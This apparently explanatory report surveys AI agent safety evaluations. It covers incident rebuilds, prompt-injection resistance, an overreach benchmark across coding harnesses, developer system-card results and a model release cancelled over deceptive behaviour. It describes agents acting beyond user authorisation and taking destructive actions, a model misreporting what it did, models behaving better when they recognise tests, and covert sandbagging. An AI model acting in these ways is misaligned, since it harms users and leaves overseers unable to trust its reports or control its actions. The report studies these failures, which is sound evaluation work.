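Claude Sonnet 5.5 is newer than the five models in the main ROGUE-AI tests. It caused harm in 12% of sessions with a hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five on the same rebuilds. It also caused no harm in 5 rebuilds where at least four of the earlier models had repeated the original mistake.

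The improvement is real for most comparisons but may be small next to the best earlier model, since the margin of error around Sonnet 5.5's 12% runs from 9% to 18%. The comparison also covers only 63 of the 108 rebuilds. A setup error left out 15, and in another 30 Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. If Sonnet 5.5 would have done badly in those 30, the 12% figure makes it look better than it is. The filter might also prevent harm in real use, but only by stopping the model from doing the work.

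A newer model might do well just because it had read about these incidents in training. To check, Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each rebuild and asked which incident it came from. The models identified only 12 of the 108 rebuilds, and those 12 produced harm about as often as the rest. Recognizing an incident therefore probably has little effect on how well a model does, although later models may have read more about the incidents.

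Models have made the clearest progress in resisting prompt injection. The researchers rebuilt twelve published attacks on real products, and the five main models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. That result somewhat overstates their resistance, because the planted text often never reached the model and some rebuilds lacked a product detail that the attack needed. When the researchers reran 8 of the attacks with more complete details, 5 succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini. Between 0 and 4 succeeded against each of the five newer models, so the weakest of them was barely better than GPT-4.1-mini.

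A model can be very good at ignoring a stranger's instructions and still cause harm when carrying out its own user's request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with instructions from an untrusted source, but caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

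A more capable model isn't always better behaved, either. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as slightly worse than an earlier model's, Mythos Preview. For the next version, 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. That version also had the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released, so it could get into more systems if it left its task.

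The current version, 5.2, comes as Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards are aimed at people who want to do harm, so they presumably do little to stop a user's agent from deleting the wrong folder.

### Overreach on harmless tasks

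Qu and colleagues' full test has 500 scenarios, none involving an attacker. They kept a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent broke more limits in it than a scripted cautious one, so that the test would distinguish careless agents from careful ones. They then ran several models inside four coding products. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did something the user hadn't authorised.

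| Model | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.7% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 11.8% | 6.6% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 12.8% | 13.5% | 13.1% | 4.5% |

Of the three models, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped most often in Claude Code and least often in Codex CLI. Anyone choosing a model by its safety record therefore needs to know which harness that record came from. A company could also make an agent overstep much less often without changing its model, or undo the benefit of a better model by running it in a more permissive harness.

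OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing, had the lowest rate with every model. It also completed slightly more tasks than the others (75%, compared with 70% to 74%), so its caution didn't visibly reduce the work done. But its figures exclude runs that timed out, and the test didn't measure how much time a person would spend on its questions.

The rates are probably too high. Software decided whether an agent had overstepped, and when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the runs it had flagged were fine. All of these errors came from one type of scenario. The test dates from May 2026, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table.

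### What developers report about their own models

For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

This is a striking improvement on the exact behaviour that caused the incident, but OpenAI tested the older model without its usual safeguards, and its statement doesn't make clear whether it tested the newer one the same way. A company that has just had a public incident is also likely to train its next model against that kind of mistake, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds. And a result of 0% doesn't mean the behaviour never happens.

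A broader test, in which OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks like those its staff give Codex, found a smaller improvement. GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). This is probably a better guide to everyday work than the 0% result, because the tasks weren't built around one known failure.

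OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic office and browsing tasks.

The next model did not continue the trend. On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model acted without the user's permission and didn't accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also reports that it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. An owner who upgrades automatically is relying on the developer to catch such a model before release, as OpenAI did here. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead and published its safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), on November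 17.

### When a model suspects a test

All these figures apply to real use only if a model behaves the same way there as in a test. Suppose a model would overstep in 10% of real sessions, but it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would then overstep in only 1% of tests. Making the model better at spotting tests would lower that figure further without making real use any safer.

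Tests of overreach may be especially easy for a model to recognise, because they have to include a temptation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model declines to exploit a "honeypot", a target planted as bait. The card also has a section on "metagaming", which means reasoning about how one is being tested or scored. A simulation of ordinary coding work is probably harder to tell from real work, which is another reason to give the 54,000 tasks more weight.

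A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. If the model did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to the system card, as quoted in Transformer, a publication about AI. A model that could hide its abilities could perhaps also hide a tendency to overstep. OpenAI nevertheless regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection against this kind of harm, with monitoring as an additional layer.

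Tests are still useful when a model fails them, because a model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to look safer than it is but rarely a reason to look more dangerous. The failures that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra are therefore stronger evidence about that model than a score of 0% is about another model. For the same reason, the true harm rates in the situations ROGUE-AI rebuilt are probably at least as high as the rates it reported.
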